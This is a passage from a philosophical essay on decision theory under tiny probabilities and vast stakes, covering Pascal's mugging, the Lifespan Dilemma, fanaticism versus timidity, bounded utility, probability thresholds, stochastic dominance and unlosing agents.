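Adam Chalmers (2017) makes the most general complaint about such agents in his University of Sydney honours thesis, *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse*. He groups Pascal's Wager, the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging as gambles that standard decision theory overvalues. He argues that anyone who follows the theory can be exploited, and that an exploiter can reorder their preferences.

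Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B. A stranger promises an extra V units of utility if the agent does B, and the agent believes this with probability p. Then

EU(B with the promise) = EU(B) + p × V,

and the agent will switch to B if

V > (EU(A) − EU(B)) / p.

The right-hand side is finite for any two acts with finite expected utilities, so some prize is always large enough to reverse the preference. After the rain forecast, the person planning their Saturday valued the film at 6 and the picnic at about 3.4. If a stranger promises them a reward for going on the picnic and they believe the promise with probability 10⁻²⁰, they will prefer the picnic when the reward is worth more than 2.6 × 10²⁰. A second stranger could reverse the preference again by promising a larger reward for seeing the film.

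In a piece for the student newspaper *Honi Soit*, Chalmers describes someone who pretends to be God and threatens people with hell unless they pay her. If they pay, she can demand more money or ask them to do bad things. If she promises rewards and punishments only in the next life, her victims will never see her break a promise, so they can't learn from experience to distrust her.

"Reordering" could mean that the agent comes to rank the two acts differently, or that it comes to want different things. Razdan uses the second sense in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint that restates the argument for AI systems. Razdan writes that the exploiter can rearrange the victim's ranking of *outcomes*, and that doing this systematically amounts to redefining the victim's utility function.

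The offer of a reward leads the person to choose the picnic without changing how much they value any outcome. They still like a dry picnic best, then the film, then a wet picnic. With no reward attached, they are still indifferent between the film and a 0.6 chance of a dry picnic. They go only because the picnic now carries a tiny chance of something they would like much more than any of these. The argument depends on their utilities staying the same, because if the offer changed how much they valued the reward, we could no longer use V to work out what they would do.

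So the change is derived, like the change that followed the weather forecast. The stranger's words raised the probability of a very good outcome given that the person goes on the picnic. If the person found out that the stranger was lying, they would go back to preferring the film, without any change in what they value. Before meeting the stranger, they would have agreed that anyone who received such a promise and believed it to that degree should go on the picnic. They have updated correctly and are dynamically consistent.

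A bribe works in the same way. An official who would rather refuse a building permit grants it for £10,000. The money reverses the official's preference between the two acts, but we wouldn't conclude that the official now likes the building more. Chalmers's argument therefore gives no example of a change in fundamental preferences, rational or otherwise.

### What is left of the complaint

There may still be something wrong with an agent that anyone can bribe in this way. Chalmers calls the mugging exploitation, but it is not a money pump, because Pascal isn't certain to lose: by his own reckoning, he has some chance of gaining 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The mugging also doesn't meet Rabinowicz's condition that an exploiter must know no more than the victim, since the mugger knows he is lying and Pascal doesn't quite know this.

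This defence is technically right but rather weak. In an ordinary fraud, we can blame the loss on the victim's false belief in the story. But Pascal is already almost certain that the mugger is lying, and he still loses his wallet even though his beliefs are about as accurate as anyone's could be.

Unlike a bribe, the offer also costs nothing to make, however large the promised prize. Someone who bribes the official has to find £10,000, which limits how many officials they can bribe and what for. Yudkowsky asks whether his own reluctance to pay comes from an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". A commenter on his post adds that once word gets around that a person gives in to such claims, everybody will make them.

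Bribes also fail on some people, such as an official who cares more about honesty than about any sum a developer could raise. But the promise of a large enough prize can sway an agent with unbounded utilities, however much it cares about honesty, because p × V can exceed any finite gap. Such an agent is reckless, meaning that it will trade any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Some philosophers call this disposition fanaticism.

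The consequences are worst for the agent's ordinary aims. Imagine a doctor who wants above all to save lives and a collector who cares only about stamps. A mugger tells them both to burn down a hospital, promising to save a vast number of lives in another dimension for the doctor and to give the collector a vast number of stamps. If both are reckless and have unbounded utilities, both will burn down the hospital. Each acts on their own values, and the doctor is appalled at what the fire will do, but nobody could tell from their conduct which of them was the doctor. Their values still determine which promises will persuade them, but have almost no influence on how they treat the people around them.

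Long odds alone don't seem to explain this. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use a spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, he will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if their expected values were equal. Most people would probably agree. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but we know roughly how unlikely, and nothing the warlord says can make his offer more worthwhile.

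Chalmers recommends ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, and others would put a limit on utility. But before changing either the decision rule or the values, we should ask whether the mugger's offer is as good as he claims.

### Promises too large to believe

Pascal's first reply was that bigger promises are less credible. This protects him only if the probability p falls at least as fast as the prize V grows, so that p × V never rises above the value of his wallet.

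Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He refuses to name a probability before he has heard the promise, because whoever speaks second in a contest to name the higher number always wins. He then proposes that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this probability by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth the wallet. The mugger then brings in his boss, who says that if he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. The expected number of days again grows without limit. Pascal can put 2ˣ into his formula, but he has to admit that he chose both formulas because they let him keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan regard this as ad hoc.

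The probability may fall for a less arbitrary reason. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more people it would put in your power. This has some appeal, since in a world with a vast number of people, hardly any can control the fate of all the rest. The penalty fits Yudkowsky's threat better than Bostrom's offer, though, because Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

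Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could apply even to hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. A steep penalty also makes some claims impossible to establish. Suppose the mugger says he can save 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people, and we therefore give his claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To bring us to even odds, he would need evidence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. He could open a door in the sky and take us on a week's tour of the Seventh Dimension, and we would still have to conclude that we were hallucinating, because the probability of a hallucination is far higher than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Some people will accept this, though it means that nothing they could see would convince them.

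Hiller and Hasan give another reason to doubt the mugger. A being that could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need to ask for ten livres in an alley, so the request is evidence that he has no such powers. They are surely right, and this may mean Pascal should believe him less after hearing the offer than before. But the request alone lowers the probability only by some fixed factor. If that factor is a million, the mugger can offset it by promising a million times as much.

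In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour imagines a mugger who relies on research rather than magic. The mugger cites published work on the risk of human extinction and on how much good humanity's long future might contain, which makes the prize much harder to dismiss as incredible.

### Possibilities that cancel

The other common reply accepts that the mugger might be telling the truth, but points out other remote possibilities. Critics of Pascal's Wager have long said that there might be a god who rewards only atheists. Similarly, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause endless suffering in some world outside ours. Typing it might equally prevent such suffering, so nobody worries about doing so.

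Hiller and Hasan develop this into what they call the "many muggers" response. A stranger suggests to Pascal that, if he keeps his wallet, somebody else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. This is outlandish, but so is the mugger's story. The mugger tricked Pascal by drawing his attention to a remote reward for paying and not to the equally remote rewards for refusing. Once Pascal considers them all, they cancel, and the only remaining difference is whether he keeps his wallet.

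If this solution works, it is attractive because it changes neither Pascal's values nor the rule of maximising expected utility. It also doesn't change how we treat more ordinary long shots. For example, a warlord who will release medicine if it snows has no counterpart who will release it if you turn her down. Hiller and Hasan similarly think we should count the slight harm from driving a car, because the emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better.

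But Yudkowsky had already objected that the cancellation must be exact. Suppose the prize is worth 10³⁰ units and has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if Pascal pays. If the probability is 0.1% smaller when he refuses, the difference is 10⁻²³, so paying adds 10⁻²³ × 10³⁰, or ten million, units of expected value. Pascal would be justified in keeping a wallet worth 5 units only if the two probabilities agreed to within about one part in two billion.

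Hiller and Hasan answer that, from Pascal's perspective, he has no reason to give either set of possibilities a greater total value. They allow that if he did, perhaps he should pay. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks he does, since people keep their word more often than chance. Others reply that we can't expect this of a being from outside the universe, or of someone who opens a conversation with an outrageous claim.

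It seems reasonable to treat the mugger's story and its rivals as equally probable when the mugger offers nothing but words, but very little evidence is needed to change this. Suppose the mugger names the card that Pascal is thinking of. This is almost certainly a conjuring trick, and no sensible person would hand over their savings because of it. Yet if it makes the mugger's story even a tenth of one per cent more probable than its rivals, Pascal should again pay.

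## Whether the remedies for extreme gambles change what an agent values

Doubting the mugger's word doesn't help when the odds of a gamble are beyond dispute. Yudkowsky (2009) describes such a gamble in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, developing an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai. You start with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a perfectly reliable salesman offers you a trade. He will multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999, lowering it to 79.99992%, and in return the length of the life you might win will become 10 raised to the power of its present length.

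You have reason to accept this trade even if extra years, like extra money, add less and less value. If the utility of a life grew only as fast as the logarithm of its length, the trade would still raise that utility from ten billion to 10^(10^10), so you accept. The salesman then offers the same trade again, this time for free, and you have the same reason to accept.

After n trades, your chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ. It reaches 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ when

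n = ln(0.8 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰) / −ln(0.999999),

which is about 2.3 billion. (If each trade multiplied the chance by 0.99999, it would take about 230 million.) You are now practically certain to die within the hour. For another penny, the salesman will give you back your original 80% chance, and most people would gladly pay. They would then be where they started, two pennies poorer.

Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him. As his salesman points out, anyone who wants to avoid the end of the path has to refuse some particular step, but every step looks worth taking.

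### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that chains like this one leave only three options. In their version, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years. Any view about such gambles must have at least one of these features:

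- Recklessness: for any sure good and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize that is better to have at that probability than the sure good.
- Timidity: however small a cut in the chance of winning we consider, there is some gamble for which no increase in the prize would make up for that cut.
- Non-transitivity: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

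To see why, suppose a view isn't timid. Then there is some proportional cut in the chance of winning, say 1%, that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for. If we start with a sure good and make 1,375 such trades, the chance of winning falls to just under one in a million, and each gamble is better than the one before. If the view is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good. A chance of exactly one in a million of the same prize is better still. The same argument works for any other probability, so the view is reckless.

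This argument doesn't mention utilities or expected values, so nobody can escape it just by giving up expected utility theory.

Non-transitive preferences have the drawbacks we saw in the case of the academic and the dean, although a cycle of 50,000 trades would be hard to exploit in practice.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, which looks more attractive because it only requires turning down one trade, is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose a timid agent won't swap a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose a machine saves 1,000 people if someone draws a golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault. If the ticket is drawn, each redesign almost certainly saves ten times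 as many people as the one before, and at worst saves one fewer. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 0.099 chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the gamble the agent refused. The agent must therefore object to at least one of the redesigns.

Kosonen (2022) illustrates recklessness in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* with a story in which Satan offers to toss a biased coin for Pascal every fifty years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next toss. If it ever lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The chance of heads in the next billion years is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected value is excellent, and so do the inhabitants of every other planet Satan visits. Maximising expected utility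 almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture in this story, even though people often defend it as the policy that almost certainly does best in the long run.

Recklessness can also lead to a sure loss. Using the definition alone, Beckstead and Thomas construct a variant of the St Petersburg game that is better than any of its prizes. Kosonen describes how to exploit someone who values such games. The victim has a ticket for an improved version with every prize one unit higher. Once they see what they have won, they will pay $100 to swap it for a new ticket to the ordinary game. Since they foresee this and would rather keep the improved ticket, they pay $50 now to rule out the swap. They could have kept the improved ticket for free by refusing both offers.

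If infinite goods are possible, a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of one to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly sure that infinite goods are impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but they spend almost everything looking for an infinite good and never become certain enough to stop.

### A limit on utility

People who find recklessness intolerable usually choose some form of timidity. This remedy might describe values the agent already has, replace those values, or leave them alone and change how the agent makes decisions.

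The most familiar remedy is to put a limit on utility. For example, suppose the utility of n more happy years is

u(n) = 1,000n / (n + 1,000).

| Happy years | Utility |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 999.001 |
| 10¹⁰ | about 999.9999 |

At first each year adds about one unit, but no life is worth as much as 1,000 units. In Bostrom's story, Pascal believes the mugger with probability 10⁻¹⁶. The promise is now worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻¹³ units, however many happy days the mugger offers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day, or nearly 0.003 units, so he keeps it. He would also refuse the first trade in the Lifespan Dilemma, because his utility is already so close to the limit that a very small cut in his chance of survival would lose him more expected utility than any longer life could add.

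But this agent also refuses trades that seem very good. Someone who is sure of a million more happy years has a utility of 999.001. Any gamble that offers a 0.999 chance of winning and gives nothing otherwise is worth less than 999, so they must turn it down, even if winning would make their life a trillion times longer.

The limit also affects choices in which no probability is small. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, someone tosses a fair coin. Under option A, heads gives you 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. Under option B, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives you two hours of misery. By our formula, the extra happy years in B are worth about 0.0001 units. If an hour of misery is as bad as an hour of happiness near the start of the scale is good, the extra hour of misery subtracts about 0.00011 units. The extra misery therefore outweighs the extra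 happy years, and A is better.

When an agent cares about the whole world and not just their own life, a limit on utility makes events they can't affect relevant to their choices. Suppose we apply the formula to the number of good lives there have ever been. Historians are 99% sure that there were a million, but there is a 1% chance that their records are fraudulent and there were only 100. One project will add 1,000 good lives if the records are accurate. Another will add a single good life if they are fraudulent. The first has an expected gain of about 0.001 units, because a world with a million good lives is already close to the limit. The second has an expected gain of about 0.008 units. The agent should therefore choose the second project, although it will help at most one person and almost certainly nobody. Beckstead and Thomas use examples like this, as does Kosonen, to show that an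 agent whose utility is limited can still favor strange long shots.

### Whether the utility function is up for grabs

In the comments on *The Lifespan Dilemma*, one reader objects to bounding the utility function with a phrase that another credits to Yudkowsky: "the utility function isn't up for grabs". Giving a bounded utility function to someone who cares about a thing without limit makes them pursue something other than what they wanted. A doctor who thinks every life matters equally can't start caring less about the billionth patient just because this would protect her from Pascal's muggers.

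The objection is sound if the agent adopts the limit in order to escape the dilemma. But some people may already have such a limit. Suppose a person with consistent preferences says, after careful thought, that a million happy years would be so good that they wouldn't accept a 0.1% risk of losing them for any longer life. A utility function only summarises preferences, so a bounded one describes this person correctly, and they haven't changed their values.

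Expected utility theory also supports unbounded values less than the objection implies. Kosonen points out that the standard sets of axioms require utility to be bounded, because they cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game. If utility has no limit, some version of that game is better than any sure prize, and so is any chance of playing it, however small. This violates Continuity, just as infinite rewards do. An agent who obeys all the axioms for such gambles therefore has no unbounded utility function for a remedy to change.

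The doctor might reply that she knows how much lives matter without consulting her preferences between gambles. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes two versions of the theory that treat this reply differently. On the first, how good each outcome is doesn't depend on preferences between gambles. If saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, a rational agent should count it as twice as good when calculating expected value. On the second, the numbers assigned to outcomes only represent the agent's preferences between gambles, so an agent can value all lives equally and still prefer saving one life for certain to a half chance of saving ten.

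This gives the doctor another way to accept a limit. She can still believe that a billion lives are a billion times as important as one, and apply the bounded formula to that total when she faces a risk, which changes only her attitude to risk. But she would then have to be extremely cautious about large gains, and would make the same odd choices about distant history.

The same curve could describe one person's values, replace another's, or represent a third person's caution. To tell which, we need to know how the person came to accept the curve and whether they have a standard of value apart from their choices between gambles.

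Wei Dai asked how the slogan fits with Yudkowsky's belief that moral arguments can and should persuade us. If unbounded utility leads to absurd decisions, that looks like an argument for changing one's mind. Another reader answered that we can learn about something that never changes, such as the set of prime numbers. Similarly, the salesman in the dilemma tells his angry customer that they have learned something about their own preferences.

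On this reading, the dilemma is evidence about our true utility function, as in the U and V model. Our horror at the end of the path suggests that the function is bounded, but our approval of each step suggests that it isn't. Someone who weighs the two will probably remain uncertain, and Beckstead and Thomas show that even a little uncertainty is enough to bring back recklessness. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and agrees with the candidate utility functions whenever those are unanimous. It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates, much as in the U and V model, and that every weight is positive. If even one candidate is unbounded, so is the sum, unless some candidates exactly cancel out. For example, the bounded formula above might have a weight of 0.999, and a function that counts happy years a weight of 0.001. The second function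 then adds 0.001 units for every happy year without limit, so a mugger only has to promise about a thousand times as much as before. The agent would have to be *certain* that their values are bounded to be safe from muggers, and it is hard to see how the dilemma could make anyone certain of that.

### Ignoring small probabilities

We could instead leave the agent's values unbounded and change the decision rule. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, thought that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton agrees. Kosonen contrasts Monton's view with that of Nicholas Smith, who argues that a rational person may ignore such probabilities but doesn't have to. If Pascal ignores the tiny probability of getting 1,000 quadrillion happy days, he can keep his wallet and still agree that those days would be wonderful.

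The simplest version of this rule ignores every outcome less probable than some threshold, such as one in a million, and applies expected utility theory to the rest. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose a rescue plan has one chance in 100,000 of saving exactly 1,000 people. This is above the threshold, so it counts. A better plan has the same chance of saving between 1,001 and 2,000 people, with each number equally likely. Each of these outcomes has a probability of only one in 100 million, so the rule ignores them all and treats the better plan as worthless.

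Dividing up a person's *choices* causes a similar problem. If the chance that a seat belt will save your life on any one journey is one in ten million, the rule lets you ignore it every time. But over 30,000 journeys the chance is about 0.3%, which is far above the threshold. Under the rule, you should wear a seat belt if you are choosing a policy for life, but you needn't if you decide before each journey.

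Beckstead and Thomas propose a version they call tail discounting, which deals with the first of these problems. An outcome is in the upper tail of a gamble if the probability of getting that outcome *or a better one* is no higher than the threshold, and in the lower tail if the probability of getting that outcome or a worse one is no higher than the threshold. The agent ignores both tails except to break ties. In the better rescue plan, only the hundred best outcomes, from 1,901 to 2,000 people saved, are in the upper tail. The agent counts the other nine hundred, so it prefers this plan to the original one.

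The threshold itself still causes problems. If it is one in a million, saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below that is no better than saving a single life with a probability slightly above it. Just above the threshold, the agent will still trade any sure good for a 1.1-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize, which hardly seems more sensible than accepting the same trade at one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might make this less objectionable, since it is also vague which long shots are absurd.

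Cut-offs of this kind also violate Independence. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent ignores chances of 1% or less. They prefer a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which saves 20 lives in expectation, to saving one life for certain. If both options then depend on a fair coin landing heads, the first becomes a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which the agent ignores, and the second becomes a 50% chance of saving one life. The agent now prefers the second.

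The reversal leaves them open to a money pump. Suppose they hold the second option before the toss and know that if the coin lands heads, they will pay a small fee to switch to the 2% chance. They dislike that plan now, so they will pay to prevent the switch. They could have kept the second option for free by never switching. Kosonen considers money pumps based on Independence an especially difficult problem for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

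### Small differences in probability

In many real choices, the outcome we care about is not improbable. When an election is close, your candidate might have an even chance of winning, and your vote might raise it from 0.5 to 0.5000001. Winning and losing are both far more likely than a threshold of one in a million. So if enough depends on the election, an agent who uses tail discounting will still make any sacrifice to vote.

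Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that people who object to giving up a sure good for a tiny probability should object equally to giving one up for a tiny *change* in probability. But a rule against both leads to circular preferences.

To see how, take a raffle with a thousand equally likely tickets, each marked with the number of lives it will save. Say an agent thinks that one more life for certain is always worth more than any change to an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. They will then agree to add one life to every ticket in exchange for taking 1,000 lives off the first ticket, and to do the same for the second ticket, the third, and so on. After a thousand exchanges, each ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so the raffle is unchanged, although the agent thought every exchange improved it.

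Tarsney's argument needs only very weak assumptions, mainly that there is always some way to make an outcome a little better and that preferences shouldn't be circular. It implies that neither limits on utility nor tail discounting can remove everything people find objectionable about extreme gambles, though it doesn't rule out either remedy. For example, a person with bounded utility who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish may still prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain. The utility of a future in which humanity flourishes is already close to the limit, so one more life adds almost nothing.

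### Dominance under background uncertainty

Tarsney's own proposal begins with the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that a rational agent never chooses a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. In *Exceeding Expectations*, he suggests that this principle might be all that rationality requires of choices between gambles.

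On its face, the principle is much too weak. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 20. The first option gives a better chance of saving at least one life, and the second gives a better chance of saving at least 20, so neither dominates the other. Even a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten.

But the donor is also uncertain about how much good there is in the rest of the world. Suppose they measure this in lives, think it is equally likely to be above or below 1,000, and assign probability e^(−d/100) to its being more than d away from 1,000. We can then work out how likely the *total* is to reach various levels under each option. The last column adds a long shot with the same expected value as the 10% gamble.

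| Total good of at least | One life for certain | 10% chance of 20 lives | One-in-a-million chance of 2 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 93.30% | 93.36% | 93.23% |
| 1,000 | 50.50% | 50.91% | 50.00% |
| 1,200 | 6.83% | 6.92% | 6.77% |

The 10% gamble now does better than the certain option at all three levels and every other level, so it dominates and the donor has to choose it. The long shot does worse at all three levels but gives a better chance of reaching a million, so the donor may accept or refuse it.

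In this way, Tarsney recovers much of the ordinary advice to maximise expected value without requiring people to pay muggers. Nobody has to choose a threshold, because the point at which the requirement stops depends on how uncertain the agent actually is. If the background uncertainty has the right shape, a long shot with a higher expected value will dominate once its probability exceeds roughly

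the sure gain / the spread of the background uncertainty,

where the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

In practice, this may permit fewer refusals than one would hope. In his 2026 book, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about how many people and animals have lived, and how well, spans a range of value equivalent to at least billions of human lives. If that range is ten billion lives and the safe option saves one, the requirement extends to probabilities as low as about one in ten billion. He concludes that someone who cares equally about all lives should probably often prefer even a very slight reduction in the risk of human extinction to saving lives for certain.

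This remedy leaves the agent's values unchanged and weakens the decision rule, so an agent may accept or refuse gambles below the line. Like a limit on utility, it makes the number of animals that lived in the Jurassic relevant to where we should send money today. It also depends on the agent caring about the total amount of good in the world. A person who cares only about their own family has much less background uncertainty, so dominance rules out far fewer of their options.

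### The case for recklessness

Given these difficulties, some philosophers think we should accept recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it is worse. Anyone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs. They must also either judge pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains, they would then sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option is best. Their judgements will also depend on distant events they can't affect, and they may have to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more.

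Wilkinson also uses background uncertainty to argue for recklessness, in an argument that Kosonen sets out. In the table, the long shot failed to dominate the certain option only because the uncertainty was too small. It would dominate if the 100 in the formula were 2 million. We can always imagine being that uncertain about a distant galaxy, but it seems that what happens there should not affect which of two options here is better. If so, the long shot was better all along. Tarsney avoids this conclusion by accepting that the background does matter.

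The idea that distant events are irrelevant also has problems. Kosonen gives an example from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell. Someone tosses a dime until it lands heads. Two St Petersburg games, one here and one in a distant galaxy, each save 2, 4, 8 or more lives depending on the number of tosses. A slightly worse version of the game saves one fewer life for each outcome. Two ordinary games should clearly be better than two of the worse ones, if we can judge each place separately.

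Suppose we also toss a penny. If it lands heads, the worse game here saves one life, and the worse game in the distant galaxy saves one fewer than twice the dime's prize. If it lands tails, the two games swap results. Each worse game still has the same chance of each result as before, but together they always save as many lives as the two ordinary games. So the pairs are equally good after all. We must therefore give up either stochastic dominance or the general principle that we can ignore what happens elsewhere. A defender of recklessness has to explain why a weaker form of that principle still holds.

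Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* uses a similar strategy against the case as a whole. He argues that some objections to moderate views affect only the less plausible ones, and that the remaining objections are equally problems for people who accept recklessness. His argument seems right about the St Petersburg cases, which cause trouble for almost everyone, but it doesn't show that any moderate view is free of strange consequences.

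Beckstead and Thomas add that our intuitions about these gambles may be unreliable. Nobody can really imagine 10^(10^10) years, and in any realistic case we would suspect a trick or a mistake in our reasoning. Recklessness also lets an agent with unbounded values keep both those values and the rule of maximising expected utility, at least for gambles with finite expected utilities. But it isn't hard to imagine the torture in Kosonen's story, or the near certainty that the coin will never land heads.

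### Where to draw the line

The slogan about the utility function suggests that a limit is arbitrary because nobody's values pick it out. This is probably true for many people. Under the formula Bn / (n + B), a limit B of 10¹² and one of 10¹⁵ give functions so similar for lives of ordinary length that we could not tell from any choice a person has ever made which one is theirs. Yet with a limit of 10¹² Pascal keeps his wallet whatever the mugger offers, while with 10¹⁵ he hands it over if the promise is large enough. If he uses his intuition about the mugger to set the limit, he is choosing it to get the answer he wants.

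Thresholds for probabilities have the same problem. Some people would ignore a gamble if they shouldn't expect gambles like it to pay off even once in their lifetime. This gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold, but they would still have to decide which gambles count as similar and justify using one lifetime as the period. If a million people each ignore a one-in-20,000 risk of death, about fifty of them will die of it.

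Tarsney's line is less arbitrary, because it depends on how uncertain the agent is about the world. However, it only marks where the requirement to maximise expected value ends. An agent who wants a definite policy for gambles below the line must still decide which of them to accept.

A probability cutoff may not be seriously objectionable just because its exact position is arbitrary. A country has good reasons to set a voting age even though nothing special happens on a person's eighteenth birthday. Similarly, Pascal has a good reason to stop somewhere before he gives everything he owns to strangers, even if he can't justify setting the cutoff at one in a million rather than one in two million.

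This defence works better for a decision rule than for a utility function. If Pascal sets his threshold for tail discounting slightly too high or too low, he will mostly misjudge gambles with probabilities near that threshold, and will treat an ordinary coin toss much as he did before. If he gets the limit on his utility wrong, he will misjudge large goods even in a fifty-fifty gamble, as with the extra 10⁸⁰ years of happiness that weren't worth one more hour of misery. So someone who cares about large goods without limit and just wants protection from muggers has a reason to prefer an arbitrary threshold to an arbitrary limit, though they will have to accept the resulting violations of Independence.

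## Agents whose preferences are settled as choices arise

To use a limit on utility or a threshold for probabilities, Pascal has to pick a number before he meets the mugger, and he has little to base it on. He could instead wait to settle the matter until a choice forces him to. An agent that works this way forms preferences as it needs them, rather than starting with a complete ranking of everything that someone might offer it. It only makes sure that its choices aren't wasteful when taken together.

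### Avoiding pointless losses

Stuart Armstrong proposed an agent of this kind in 2014 and called it an unlosing agent. The usual reason for obeying the axioms of expected utility theory is that an agent who violates them can suffer a pointless loss, by which Armstrong means one that brings neither a benefit nor any possibility of one. Paying three taxi fares to get back to where you started is a pointless loss, but buying a losing lottery ticket isn't, because the ticket might have won.

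In a well-known example, someone in San Francisco prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. Many people conclude that this person should work out which city they like best and go there. Armstrong thinks they can avoid paying for endless taxi rides without doing that. They could take a taxi to Oakland and another to San Jose, notice that a third would bring them back to San Francisco, and stay put. Or they could notice the circle at the start and not go anywhere.

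An unlosing agent can start with preferences as incomplete and circular as an ordinary person's, plus a rule against pointless losses. It keeps track of its past choices and breaks a circle of preferences only when its next decision would otherwise risk such a loss.

The city where someone ends up depends on where they started, which seems silly. Armstrong replies that a utility function would be just as arbitrary. The person's preferences give them no reason to drop one part of the circle rather than another, so ranking the cities in advance also means relying on something else, such as their mood that day.

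But if the person stops in San Jose, they have paid two fares to reach a city they ranked below the one they left. They must call this a pointless loss unless they give up their preference for San Francisco over San Jose.

One commenter's example shows that even a rule against completing circles doesn't protect such an agent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay more than $1 for each improvement. It draws one of the three at random, and may then pay $1 to swap it for the one it prefers, and another $1 to swap again. If it draws A, it swaps to C and then to B. If it draws B, it ends with C, and if it draws C, it ends with A. It never returns to the item it started with, so the rule doesn't stop it. Yet it still has a one in three chance of ending with each item and is $2 poorer, which is a bad deal however we rank the items.

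Armstrong answered that the agent should break circles early. If we asked it before the draw, it would choose a free draw over one that costs $2. This is reasonable, but it requires the agent to look ahead as well as remember.

As the agent makes more choices, fewer of its preferences remain unsettled, and Armstrong expects it to behave more like an expected-utility maximiser. He describes the maximiser as an unlosing agent that has already faced every possible choice between lotteries. The maximiser's designer has to settle all its preferences at the start, including those about options that will never come up, whereas an unlosing agent never has to rank two outcomes that it knows to be impossible.

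A commenter objected that an agent that might end up with either of two utility functions, depending on which choices it faces, is not yet maximising anything. It would do better by either function if it followed that function from the start. This seems right, so the agent comes to resemble a utility maximiser only over time.

### Filling gaps one comparison at a time

Preferential gaps are easier to defend than cyclic preferences. Suppose someone can inherit either their aunt's piano or her letters, and has no preference between them. If they were indifferent, adding £50 to the piano would make them prefer it. But they may well still have no preference. They would then have a preferential gap, which violates Completeness.

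Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, say preferences may have gaps for ordinary reasons, such as when the options are obscure or take too long to compare. A commenter on Anna Salamon's post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* gives the example of a designer who wants a vase to be strong, light, cheap and large, but can't have all of these at once. Engineers usually combine such aims into a single score before searching for the best design, so they have to guess the trade-offs. The commenter thinks designers discover which trade-offs they would accept only by comparing several good vases.

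Blume and colleagues represent an agent with gaps by a set of pairs, each consisting of a utility function u and a probability function p. The agent ranks a at least as high as b exactly when

the expected utility of a is at least that of b for every pair (u, p) in the set.

If the pairs disagree, the agent has a gap. An agent with complete preferences needs only one pair.

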